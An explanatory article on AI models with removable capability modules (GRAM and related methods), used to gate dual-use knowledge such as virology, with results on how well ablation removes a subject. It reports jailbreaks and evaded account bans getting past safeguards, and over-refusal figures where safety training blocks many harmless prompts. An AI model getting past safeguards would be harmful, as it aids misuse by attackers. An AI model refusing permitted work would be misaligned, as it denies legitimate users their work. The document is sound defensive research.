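# Oversight of AI models whose capabilities depend on which module is attached

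## What is a model with selectable modules?

A model with selectable modules is an AI model with a general-purpose core and several removable modules, so whoever runs it can choose which abilities it has each time. The core is active in every deployment. Each module is a separable set of weights that holds one capability, such as virology or cybersecurity. From one trained model, a developer could run the core alone for the public, the core with the virology module for a vaccine laboratory, and the core with the cybersecurity module for a team that repairs software. The fullest experimental evidence on such models comes from *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its method is called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

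### Weights, layers and the MLP block

A language model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights, arranged in a series of matrices. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well across a huge body of text. The developer then holds the weights fixed and runs the model to answer requests, a stage known as inference. The weights are unlabeled, and knowledge of virus replication and French cooking is normally spread over the same matrices, so either is hard to remove afterwards.

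Most current language models are Transformers, which are stacks of near-identical layers. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. The two main parts of a layer are attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token's vector separately. The MLP block multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of intermediate values, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each intermediate value belongs to one "neuron", and the block's output is the sum of the neurons' contributions.

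Because the output is a sum, an engineer can add a group of extra neurons to the block and later leave that group out, and the rest of the sum can still be computed. Attaching such a module at inference means including its term in every layer, and ablating it means dropping that term. Whether the model still performs well without the term depends on how the developer trained it, and ordinary training does not guarantee that it will.

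### The dual-use problem

A capability is dual-use when the same knowledge can be used to help or to harm. A vaccine laboratory may want a model that can explain how a virus escapes the immune system, because the vaccine has to work despite that escape. An attacker could use the same explanation to make a virus more dangerous.

Real requests are about as ambiguous as the textbook case. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, describes a grant application for work on the chikungunya virus that would have increased its transmissibility and ability to evade immunity. An Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with the application in May 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that such research has legitimate uses in vaccines and treatments, but it was more concerned because the project had links to a military research institute while the application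 described the researchers as civilians. Over 30 days, the company counted about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity. It could not be certain whether the people behind them intended harm, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

Developers now limit the misuse of dual-use knowledge mostly by training models to refuse, running classifiers over inputs and outputs, and restricting accounts. None of these safeguards removes that knowledge from the weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that a determined attacker may still "jailbreak" a model, that is, get past its defences to the underlying knowledge. Users can also get around account restrictions. Singh reports that after Anthropic banned the accounts in the chikungunya case, the operator came back with new identities.

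Safeguards also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, or harmless requests that were blocked. The company continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, so the vaccine laboratory's central questions remained blocked. Vetting users and giving the trusted ones a better model does not help much either. In their post on the research, Roland and colleagues object that tiered access applies to whole models and whole accounts, so a user gets either every capability the model has or a model that is weaker at everything.

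The alternative is to control what the weights contain. Data filtering does this most directly. The developer trains a model from scratch without the texts that teach virology, for example, so a jailbreak can draw out little knowledge of it. But each filtered training run produces one fixed set of capabilities. Serving five kinds of user with different needs requires five runs, and in experiments by Roland and colleagues, filtering used five times the training compute of a single model. Covering every combination of four sensitive subjects would take sixteen runs. The developer would also have to keep each model loaded on its own hardware, including the models few people use. Anthropic calls the cost prohibitive for the largest models. Modules are an attempt to get the effect of many filtered models from one training run.

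This argument for modules is sound, but modules leave two problems unsolved. First, someone still has to decide who gets the virology module, and applicants who present a military project as civilian can mislead that person just as they can mislead a classifier. Second, Roland and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous knowledge may overlap so heavily with ordinary biology that no method, including filtering, can separate the two cleanly.

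### Four designs

Engineers can make part of a model selectable in several ways, which differ in what a person can switch off and what the model loses as a result.

**Adapters added after training.** The usual form of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The developer freezes the core and trains a small correction to its matrices. Where the core uses a matrix $W$, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, where $A$ has only $r$ rows, $B$ has only $r$ columns, and $r$ is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 16 holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. In *AdapterSwap* (2024), Fleshman and Van Durme used adapters for access control. They trained a separate adapter on each restricted group of documents and, at inference, excluded the adapters that the user's permissions did not cover. In their hypothetical hospital, a cardiologist and a finance officer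 ask what an average cardiac visit costs and get answers that draw on different records. In a test on web documents with the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) was 1.9 with access to the right adapter and 28.2 without it. However, excluding an adapter removes only what that adapter added. If the core was trained on the virology literature, detaching a virology adapter leaves that knowledge in place. Roland and colleagues therefore put the adapters in their comparison on a core that they had trained without the dual-use data.

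**Modules trained in from the start.** GRAM belongs here. Before training begins, the developer adds a small group of neurons to every MLP block for each sensitive subject, and during training the subject label on a text determines which weights that text may change, so that virology collects mainly in the virology module. The output of a block is then

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

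where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the vector that enters the block, $E_1$ is the core's own MLP, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is a switch with the value 0 or 1. The core's switch $m_1$ is always 1. In the 800-million-parameter model of Roland and colleagues the core had 6,400 neurons per block and each of four modules had 640. The always-active core matters. An earlier design called DEMix had separate modules for separate subjects but no shared core, and each module had to learn basic language again from its own limited data.

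**Experts in a mixture-of-experts model.** A layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and only some of them run. This structure resembles GRAM, but the selection works differently. A trained component, the router, scores the experts for every token, and the highest scorers run, for example 8 out of 128 in the models trained for *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026). The aim is to save computation, and no person decides what a given expert is for. Experts in standard models tend to specialise in surface patterns such as prepositions and punctuation, and a single task uses most of them. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, a standard model lost 10 percentage points on tests of that subject; with an eighth of the experts it lost 15. Their own model lost 1 and 3 points, because during training they made all the tokens of a document draw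 on one shared pool of experts. These scores measure how well the retained experts work. Access control also requires knowing what the model can no longer do, which these scores don't measure.

**A dial that lowers a model's effective rank.** Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, do without separate parts for separate subjects. They rewrite a weight matrix as a sum of simple factors in a fixed order and let the operator keep only the first $g$ of them:

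$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} B_{(:,i)}A_{(i,:)}.$$

Here $B_{(:,i)}$ is a column of one matrix and $A_{(i,:)}$ is a row of another. Lowering $g$ shrinks the range of computations the model can carry out, and raising it again restores them. A model trained only at full rank can behave erratically when its rank is reduced, so Rauba and colleagues fine-tune it at both full rank and a randomly drawn lower rank in every step. Each setting of $g$ includes all the lower ones, whereas modules can give one user virology without cybersecurity and another user cybersecurity without virology. Rauba and colleagues do report selective suppression of targeted capabilities, with limited damage elsewhere, under various policies for setting $g$. In their design, a separate component chooses $g$ using signals from each request.

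### What is in use in 2026

Operators commonly serve adapters per request. *LoRA Adapters*, the documentation for the widely available serving program vLLM, describes keeping one base model in memory with several adapters. The caller selects an adapter by naming it in the request as if it were a separate model, and requests for different adapters can run in parallel. An operator can also load, unload or replace an adapter while the server runs, and can put new weights under an existing name. vLLM's developers warn that loading adapters at run time carries security risks and should not be used in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes a serving system, Dynamo, that also loads and unloads adapters without restarting its worker machines.

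Apple's on-device model used to be a convenient consumer example, but descriptions of it go out of date quickly. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* let outside developers train an adapter of about 160 megabytes for their own app, while many apps shared one base model. Version 26.0.0 of that toolkit is the last and does not work with the version 27 operating systems. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the reply to a developer who asked for an update was that support for adapters had ended as of OS 27. Apple's current reference page, *SystemLanguageModel*, lists a base version and versions specialised for uses such as content tagging, but no option for a custom adapter.

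Apple still uses specialised adapters in its own products, for instance on its server-based image model for a feature that reframes photographs. Its largest on-device language model has 20 billion parameters (weights), of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. A small part of the model selects a set of experts for each prompt, and the device loads them from storage and joins them to weights that are always active. The selection can change while the model is generating its answer. This design is meant to fit a large model into a phone's memory, and the selection does not depend on who the user is or whether they are trusted.

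Removable modules for dangerous knowledge are still at the research stage. Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted text, which is only a proxy for performance on real tasks. They did not put the models through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and they do not know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. Anthropic says it does not use GRAM in any of its production models and is unsure whether it ever will.

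### Configurations and the object under test

A configuration is the core plus whichever modules are attached to it. Roland and colleagues call a configuration's set of abilities its "capability profile". The full system is the configuration with every module attached. With $n$ modules there are $2^n$ configurations, so GRAM's four modules give sixteen configurations, from the core alone to the full system.

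A developer need not allow all sixteen configurations. Under a one-at-a-time rule, at most one module may be attached in any deployment. This follows the security principle of least privilege, under which a user should have only the permissions the task requires. The vaccine laboratory, for example, does not need a module for attacking computer networks. With four modules, the rule permits five configurations, the core alone and the core with each single module. Roland and colleagues compared these five with separately filtered models. Only the software that sets the switches enforces the rule, because the same weights file can run in all sixteen configurations.

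If a model has two or more modules, a rule that allows only one at a time excludes the full system. Suppose a developer runs its safety tests once, with all four modules attached, reasoning that this version can do the most, and then serves the model under the one-at-a-time rule. No user ever reaches the tested version, and the five configurations that people do use (no module, or one of the four) were never tested. A developer can test and serve the same set of weights with a conventional model, but a safety result for a modular model means little without knowing which configuration the developer tested and which one is running.

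## How is a capability confined to a module?

A developer confines a capability to a module by controlling which weights learn from which texts. In ordinary training, every text can change every weight, so knowledge of virology spreads through the whole model. Roland and colleagues limit which weights can learn from texts labeled, for example, "virology" or "cybersecurity", using a rule that can be applied one batch at a time.

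### What runs and what learns

Training on a batch, which is a small group of texts, takes two passes. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token, and a number called the loss measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. In the backward pass, the training program computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An optimizer then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. For every batch, GRAM sets which modules take part in the forward pass and which weights the optimizer may change.

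The forward pass uses the layer formula given earlier, so the core's MLP always runs and the switches determine which modules add a term. For the backward pass, the developer divides the weights into sets and gives each set its own optimizer. The core set contains the core's MLP blocks, attention, the table that turns tokens into vectors, and everything else shared by all configurations. Each module's weights form their own set. The batch's label determines what happens, without a trained router.

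On a batch of general text, the core runs and the optimizer updates it. With probability $p_{cr}$, the program attaches one randomly chosen module and updates that module too. Without this step, a module would never have run on general text, and attaching it later could disturb the core's predictions.

On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module run while the other modules stay off. The optimizer always updates the virology module but updates the core only with probability $p_{as}$. If $p_{as}$ is 0.5, a hundred virology batches update the virology module a hundred times and the core about fifty times. Another setting, $p_{af}$, controls how often training uses batches from each sensitive subject.

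In their experiment on realistic dual-use data, Roland and colleagues set $p_{as}$ to 0.5, so the core learned from some of the virology texts. They also drew virology batches at three times the subject's natural share of the data. Together, these settings imply that the core received about 1.5 times as many virology updates as it would in one ordinary pass through the data. The separation therefore can't come from keeping virology texts away from the core.

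The confinement more likely comes from the module being present whenever the model trains on a virology text. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) explains how this works in a similar design. Shared weights receive updates from every kind of text, and many of those updates interfere with one another. Weights reserved for one source receive much less interference, so they fit the facts specific to that source first. The loss on those facts is then small, and so is the gradient that reaches the shared weights. Later updates from other texts gradually erase what the shared weights had learned about them. GRAM meets the same conditions, but Roland and colleagues have not traced the process directly in their models.

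The method adds little computation to training. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model has 49.2 million weights. Four modules add about 197 million, so the stored model is roughly a quarter larger, but a configuration with one module uses only about 6% more weights than the core alone. Roland and colleagues adjusted the length of training so that GRAM used the same total computation as an ordinary model. They concede that the engineering is a burden, because the training code has to send each gradient to the right set of weights, and developers of the largest models may prefer to avoid that complexity.

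### The compute ratio

Raw losses are hard to compare across subjects and model sizes, because each further drop in loss takes more training than the last. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into amounts of training. They train a reference model, an ordinary Transformer, on all the data, general and dual-use. During that training they measure its loss on each subject about a hundred times and fit a curve $L_i(s)$, the loss on subject $i$ after $s$ steps. For any other model they read the curve backwards and find the step at which the reference had the same loss. The compute ratio is that step divided by the step for the reference's own final loss:

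$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{s_{\text{model}}}{s_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad L_i(s_{\text{model}}) = \ell_{\text{model}}, \quad L_i(s_{\text{ref}}) = \ell_{\text{ref}}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{model}}$ is the other model's loss on test text for subject $i$, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's final loss on the same text.

To illustrate the score with invented numbers, suppose the reference model's loss on virology after $s$ training steps is $L(s) = 10\,s^{-0.1}$. After its full 10,000 steps, its loss is $10 \times 10{,}000^{-0.1} \approx 3.98$. A second model, with its virology module ablated, has a loss of 4.27. The reference model reached that loss after $(10/4.27)^{10} \approx 5{,}000$ steps, halfway through its training, so the second model's compute ratio is 0.5.

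In this example, the loss rose by only 7%, but the compute ratio halved. A ratio of 0.5 means that the model predicts virology texts as well as the reference model did halfway through training. The reference model may have learned a good deal of virology by then, so the ratio does not mean that the model has lost half of its virology knowledge. A ratio above 1 means that the model has a lower loss than the reference model ever reached. Calculating that ratio requires extending the fitted curve past the end of training.

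Roland and colleagues report three average compute ratios: the core score on general text, the retain score on subjects whose modules are attached, and the forget score on subjects whose modules are off. A good access-control method has high core and retain scores and a low forget score. The ideal forget score is zero, but no method reaches it on average, because a model that has learned English from other texts can already predict much of a virology paper. The practical comparison is with the forget score of a model trained with data filtering.

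### Children's stories

The first test used *Simple Stories*, a collection of two million machine-written children's stories sorted into 48 topics. Roland and colleagues made the first four topics in alphabetical order removable: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The other 44 topics formed the general data. The model had 26 million parameters and eight layers. Each MLP block had 1,856 core neurons and each module had 192, so the core plus one module matched the reference model's block width of 2,048. Roland and colleagues set $p_{as}$ to 0.3.

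The experiments compared GRAM with four alternatives. Data filtering trained five separate models. LoRA branching trained a core without the four topics, froze it, then trained an adapter for each topic. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, further trained a finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible on the unwanted stories. DEMix, the older design without a shared core, used modules of equal size. Each figure below is an average over three training runs.

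| Method | Core | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA branching | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM came within 0.02 of filtering on every score, using one training run instead of five. LoRA branching had a lower forget score but also a clearly weaker core, because training the adapters used up part of the same fixed budget. DEMix's model was equally bad at everything, so its forget score of 0.26, the lowest in the table, is not evidence of the best removal. A forget score should be read alongside the model's other scores.

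The forget figures also differ widely between topics, which the averages don't show. With all four modules ablated, Roland and colleagues report figures for the core of 0.61 for deadlines and 0.69 for aliens, but 0.85 for cultural traditions and 0.90 for bygone eras. Filtered models showed almost the same pattern, from 0.64 to 0.90. A model that has never trained on stories about the past can predict them nearly as well as one that has, presumably because they read much like other stories. Ablating a module removes only what the model learned from that topic beyond what it learned from the rest of its training.

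In one sample prompt, a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside his home. With the alien module attached, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module ablated, the story was still coherent, but Samuel found tiny robots working in the fields instead.

Roland and colleagues also raised the number of removable topics from four to twenty while keeping removable text at a fifth of the data. The core score stayed around 0.88 and the retain score between 0.89 and 0.91. The forget score ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 and rose modestly as the number of topics grew. The design can therefore support a fair number of modules at once, at least in a very small model trained on children's stories.

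### Dual-use text

The second experiment used 16 billion tokens of general text, mostly educational web pages, plus program code and scientific papers. The removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for rare or proprietary code. Each supplied about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The ordinary scientific papers in the general text were converted in the same way as the dual-use ones. Without them, a high loss on virology papers could have meant only that the core had not been trained on text laid out like a scientific paper.

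Roland and colleagues averaged the scores over the five configurations that a one-at-a-time rule allows:

| Method | Core | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| LoRA branching | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 |

GRAM, filtering and LoRA branching remove a capability to a similar degree. MaxEnt has the lowest forget score, but a little further training on the forbidden subject reversed most of its effect.

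GRAM's higher retain score is harder to interpret because the comparison does not separate two possible causes. Roland and colleagues suggest that the virology module benefits from training alongside the other dual-use subjects, which a filtered model never gets. But they also sampled dual-use batches for GRAM at three or four times their natural share, and they describe no such oversampling for the filtered models.

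The ratio for each subject is a better guide to how well GRAM removes a dangerous capability than the average forget score, which makes removal look more thorough than it was for the two hazardous subjects. With only the virology module attached, the ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. The average of the three is 0.49, but without Lisp, the one subject that poses no danger, it is about 0.7. LoRA branching gave the same pattern, with 0.10, 0.60 and 0.72, so the cause probably lies in the subjects. Lisp looks like almost nothing else in the data, whereas papers on networks and operating systems share much of their vocabulary with ordinary writing about computers.

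Roland and colleagues also measured the loss on individual tokens. In a sentence about how herpes simplex virus lies dormant in the body, ablating the virology module raised the loss mainly on words such as "latency", "expression" and "viral". The loss on grammatical words and general vocabulary hardly changed. This is consistent with the module holding virology and little else, though they chose the sentences to illustrate the effect.

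A module can be partly on. Multiplying a module's output by a number between 0 and 1 made its subject's compute ratio rise steadily with that number, while the core score stayed flat. An operator could in principle grant partial access to a subject.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, using more data for larger models, from about 1 billion general tokens for the smallest to 99 billion for the largest. The amount of dual-use text stayed at 1% of the amount of general text. They report scores for only one configuration, the core with the virology module.

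GRAM's forget score fell from 0.70 at 50 million parameters to 0.49 at 800 million and 0.42 at 5 billion. Filtering's score fell from 0.67 to 0.49 and then to 0.42, so the two methods' forget scores were indistinguishable at the largest size. Core scores stayed above 0.89 throughout. The results at the two largest sizes come from one training run each.

Roland and colleagues guess that removal looks better in a larger model because the model has already learned general language. In their explanation, most of what a small model learns from a cybersecurity paper is general language, which it could have learned from any text. More of a larger model's improvement comes from the subject itself, which general text can't supply.

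Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms, even though the score falls as models grow. Each score compares a model with a reference of the same size, and the references improved faster than the models with ablated modules. Misuse depends on the absolute level, so a future core that learns enough biology from general text could help an attacker even if its compute ratio on virology is low.

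GRAM's retain score jumped to 1.51 at 5 billion parameters, out of line with the rest of the series, while filtering scored 1.01 and LoRA branching 1.05. The cause seems to be a change in the training code. A large batch does not fit into memory, so the program processes it in pieces, adds up the gradients and updates the weights once. In the smaller GRAM models, all the pieces behind one update had the same label and followed the same rule. This weakened the modules, for reasons that Roland and colleagues have not confirmed, and they compensated by drawing dual-use text more often. For the 5-billion-parameter model, they mixed differently labelled pieces in each update and kept the gradients separate. This removed the weakness, but they left the oversampling in place, and the virology module then learned more than they had intended.

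A check at 200 million parameters supports this account. With the oversampling off, switching to mixed pieces raised GRAM's retain score from 0.75 to 1.11 and its core score from 0.94 to 0.99, while the forget score barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69. This suggests the forget score at 5 billion parameters is sound even though the retain score is inflated. Roland and colleagues believe better settings would bring the retain score close to filtering's, but that value is an estimate.

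For the smaller models, the researchers had raised the oversampling partly to bring GRAM's retain scores closer to those of filtering, so some of the agreement between the two methods on retained subjects comes from tuning.

### How much should the core learn?

The developer controls the separation directly by setting $p_{as}$, the chance that a dual-use batch also updates the core. On the children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied it from 0, where labelled stories on the four removable topics never update the core, to 1, where they always do.

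| $p_{as}$ | Core | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Letting the core learn from the removable topics raises all the scores together. The core becomes a better model of stories in general, which gives the modules more to build on, but it also keeps more of those topics after the modules are removed. The strictest setting therefore lowers performance even for users who have every permission they need. The gap between the retain and forget scores narrows only from 0.19 to 0.15, so a developer mostly chooses a level for both scores and has less influence on the gap.

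Even when the core learned from every text (a setting of 1), ablating a module lowered the score on its topic to 0.89, so the module was not redundant. This fits the idea that weights reserved for a topic learn much of it first.

Roland and colleagues recommend values between 0.3 and 0.5. They ran the sweep only on stories, and nobody has published the same curve for virology or cybersecurity. A developer who served a modular model would have to choose a value before training, because changing it afterwards would require retraining. The developer would have a commercial incentive to choose a high value, which improves every score that customers notice. An outside assessor would want to know which value the developer chose.

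### When labels are missing

Everything so far assumes that the training data is labelled correctly, which is unrealistic at the scale of the web. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the hazardous texts, but only 44% of the texts it flags are hazardous. Filtering with it would discard more than 8% of the training data.

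To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues removed them from half of the training data for models of 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA branching have to treat unlabelled text as general text, so they train the core on any unlabelled virology. On an unlabelled batch, GRAM runs every module and updates all of them along with the core.

With all modules ablated, GRAM's forget score was 0.60, against 0.85 for both data filtering and LoRA branching. Its core score was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. GRAM removed considerably more than data filtering, which is normally the standard that other removal methods try to match. However, this is not quite the same model as in the main experiments, because Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10% of the reference model's MLP width to 1.25% and the core to 95%.

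The proposed explanation for why knowledge from unlabelled virology texts also collects in the virology module is an effect called absorption. Training on labelled virology texts first makes that module the part of the model that predicts virology best. When an unlabelled virology text arrives later, with all modules running, the virology module responds most strongly and receives most of the update.

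Shilov and colleagues have the most direct evidence for absorption, from a model of 64 million parameters trained on stories in English and Spanish. They reserved some weights for Spanish and trained the model with correct labels. They then lifted all restrictions and measured the gradients on new texts. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish texts produced their largest gradients in the Spanish weights, and English texts produced theirs in the shared weights. However, both languages produced gradients of fairly similar size in the shared weights. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of a gradient matters as well as its size, which would leave part of the mechanism unexplained.

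Some Spanish leaked into the shared weights. In one run, the model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. With its Spanish weights ablated, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leak of about 0.7%. The leak stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text had no label. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more. The decrease with size is encouraging, but Spanish and English are much easier to tell apart than virology and cell biology.

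In both studies, the missing labels were a random sample. A real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of text, such as dangerous instructions written in slang. If the module never trains on labelled text of that kind, it may start out no better than the core at predicting it, and the core could learn the knowledge instead. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as a question for future work. For safety, this is probably the most important open question about absorption, because the texts a classifier misses may well be the ones an attacker finds most useful.

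### Related methods

GRAM combines parts of several earlier designs. It takes the idea of one module per subject from DEMix. It also draws on gradient routing, introduced by Cloud and colleagues in 2024, where the label on a text determines which weights may learn from it. Shilov and colleagues describe the original version as blocking the error signal at the intermediate values inside certain layers. This also changes the gradients of weights that should have trained normally, and it lets some information from restricted texts into matrices that should not have learned from them.

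For labelled texts on the restricted subject, selective gradient masking calculates every gradient in the normal way and then discards those for the shared weights, so these texts never update the shared weights, as in GRAM with $p_{as}$ at 0. The model trains on general texts with the restricted weights set to zero, so it learns to work without them. The restricted weights include attention heads as well as MLP neurons.

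Shilov and colleagues tested this on biology with a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. With the reserved parts masked, the model was worse at biology than either comparison model at any given level of general ability, which is what a developer wants when removing a capability. It needed about 5% or 6% more computation to reach the same general loss (the paper gives both figures). The method produces only two versions of a model, with and without the restricted subject. GRAM extends the idea to several subjects that an operator can select separately.

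The natively unlearnable models of Ghosal and colleagues separate far more sources, and can switch off a single one, such as one encyclopedia article. Each layer has a group of shared neurons and a large pool of others, called sinks. A random number generator, seeded with the source's name, picks the sinks that run whenever the model trains on that source. In their Wikipedia experiment, every layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each of about 6 million articles used 100 of the sinks. Two articles may share a few sinks, but hardly ever the whole set, so the number of separable sources can far exceed the number of neurons.

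They trained a 1-billion-parameter model in this way and tested it with questions built from the articles. When they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar other article, the model mostly lost facts that appeared only in the first article and kept facts that several articles shared. A model trained from scratch without the article behaved similarly. In a second experiment, they treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. Without the books' sinks, the model's loss on the text matched that of a model never trained on them. Average scores on four general benchmarks were about the same as for an ordinary model, at 0.560 and 0.555.

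This method allows the shared neurons to learn from every source, so the separation depends entirely on the sinks learning the specific facts first. That it still worked makes the same explanation more plausible for GRAM. However, the method has limits that matter for access control. When Ghosal and colleagues made the sets of sinks overlap more, slightly more specific knowledge leaked into the shared neurons. The method also preserves what several sources have in common, so switching off the sinks for one virology paper would leave everything that other papers also report. To remove all of virology, the developer would have to define it as one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues describe requests that do not match a predefined source as an open problem.

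### Can a finished model be split?

All of these methods intervene during training. Several results suggest that it does not work well to take an existing model, find the parts that store virology knowledge and make them removable, though this would take far fewer resources.

Mixture-of-experts models are the obvious candidates for confining a capability to a module, since they already consist of parts. As the previous section described, a standard model of this kind performed poorly after losing most of its experts, while EMO, the model Wang and colleagues trained, still performed well. The two had the same architecture and were trained on the same trillion tokens, so the difference came from EMO's training objective. Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the expert pool from document to document, so that the model would later work with groups of experts of different sizes.

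EMO needs no subject labels, which makes it easier to train than GRAM. But this is a weakness for access control, because nobody decides in advance which experts will hold virology knowledge. An operator would have to find those experts after training and then show that the remaining experts can't do the same work. EMO's scores don't measure whether they can.

Ordinary models without experts look even less promising. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, examined 939,008 neurons in three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They measured each neuron's average activity on four groups of school and university subjects, then calculated each group's share of the total. A neuron equally active on all four would have a 25% share for each. No neuron had a share above 60% for any group, and 99% of them stayed below about 39%. A simple classifier could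 still name the subject group from the models' internal activity with more than 85% accuracy, so the information is present but no particular set of neurons is reserved for it.

Armstrong and colleagues got a very different result when they compared English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons passed the 60% mark. Switching off the 2% of neurons most selective for one of the four sharply raised the loss on that one and barely changed the loss on the others. Their explanation is that Chinese and English texts consist of different tokens, so training pushes them towards different neurons without any special rule. Biology and physics questions use mostly the same English words, so training pushes them towards the same neurons.

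Dual-use subjects resemble the second case. A virology paper and a harmless paper on cell biology share most of their vocabulary, and access control needs to isolate the difference between them. GRAM's own results show a similar contrast, where Lisp almost disappeared and cybersecurity did not. Even the cleaner divisions can have side effects. When Armstrong and colleagues switched off the neurons for program code, accuracy on mathematical word problems fell by 16 to 24 percentage points, although the problems were in plain English.

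This evidence has limits. Armstrong and colleagues looked for subjects in individual neurons, but a subject could instead occupy a combination of many neurons that a better method might isolate. Switching off the neurons most associated with a subject also damaged that subject up to 2.4 times as much as the others, so there is some specialisation. But unlearning methods, which can change any weight, have a similar problem. When Ghosal and colleagues used two of them to remove a single Wikipedia article from an ordinary model, knowledge of related articles declined about as fast as knowledge of the target.

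A developer can still add modules late, but only if the core never learned the subject. A developer whose model has already learned virology would have to start again with filtered data. LoRA branching adds modules late, and it nearly matched GRAM when only one module was attached. In models of 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues also tried GRAM with LoRA adapters instead of its small MLPs, and LoRA branching with small MLPs instead of adapters. The scores hardly changed within either training method, so the shape of the module matters much less than which weights learned from which texts.

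## Does a test of the full system hold for the configuration that runs?

A developer can apply a full-system test result to a smaller configuration only if detaching modules changes the result in a predictable direction. There is some reason to expect this for capabilities, because a model with fewer modules has less stored knowledge to draw on, but none for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Developers therefore need to consider capability tests and behaviour tests separately.

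### The ceiling assumption

Let $c(S)$ be a model's score on some task with the set of modules $S$ attached, and let $c(\text{full})$ be the score of the full system. The ceiling assumption is that detaching a module never raises a score. An engineer can turn the full system into any other configuration by detaching modules one at a time. If the score never rises along the way, then

$$c(S) \le c(\text{full})$$

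for every configuration $S$ and every task.

If no configuration scores higher than the full system, testing only the full system would save a lot of work. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra precautions once it scores 60% on a test of laboratory virology, and the full system scores 40%. All sixteen configurations of a four-module model would then score 40% or less, so one test would clear them all. A high score is less useful, because if the full system scores 75%, the developer knows that one configuration is above the threshold but still has to find out which of the other fifteen are.

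The full system may do worse than a smaller configuration, even though it contains every module in that configuration. It is only sure to do at least as well if it can ignore modules that aren't helping, and GRAM has no mechanism for that. An attached module adds its term to the output of every MLP block for every token, whatever the text is about. Later layers receive the changed vector, which may improve or worsen the result.

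Refusals can also distort the comparison between configurations, because a model that refuses a question scores nothing on it, whatever it knows. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model on adversarial prompts cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%, but raised refusals of plainly harmless prompts from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. If detaching a module made a model refuse less, the smaller configuration could outscore the full system on a virology exam without knowing any more virology. To test properly whether the full system's capability is a ceiling for the smaller configurations, a developer would have to use versions of the model that don't refuse.

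### One module against four

The best available check on the assumption comes from Roland and colleagues, who ran their 800-million-parameter models with only the virology module attached, then with all four. They did the same with LoRA adapters, adding the adapters' corrections together. The models had no refusal training, so refusals could not distort the scores. The figures are compute ratios, where 1.0 equals an ordinary model trained on all the data.

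| Test text | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all four | LoRA, virology only | LoRA, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.948 | 0.761 |
| Virology | 0.985 | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.780 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.760 | 0.949 | 0.723 | 0.790 |
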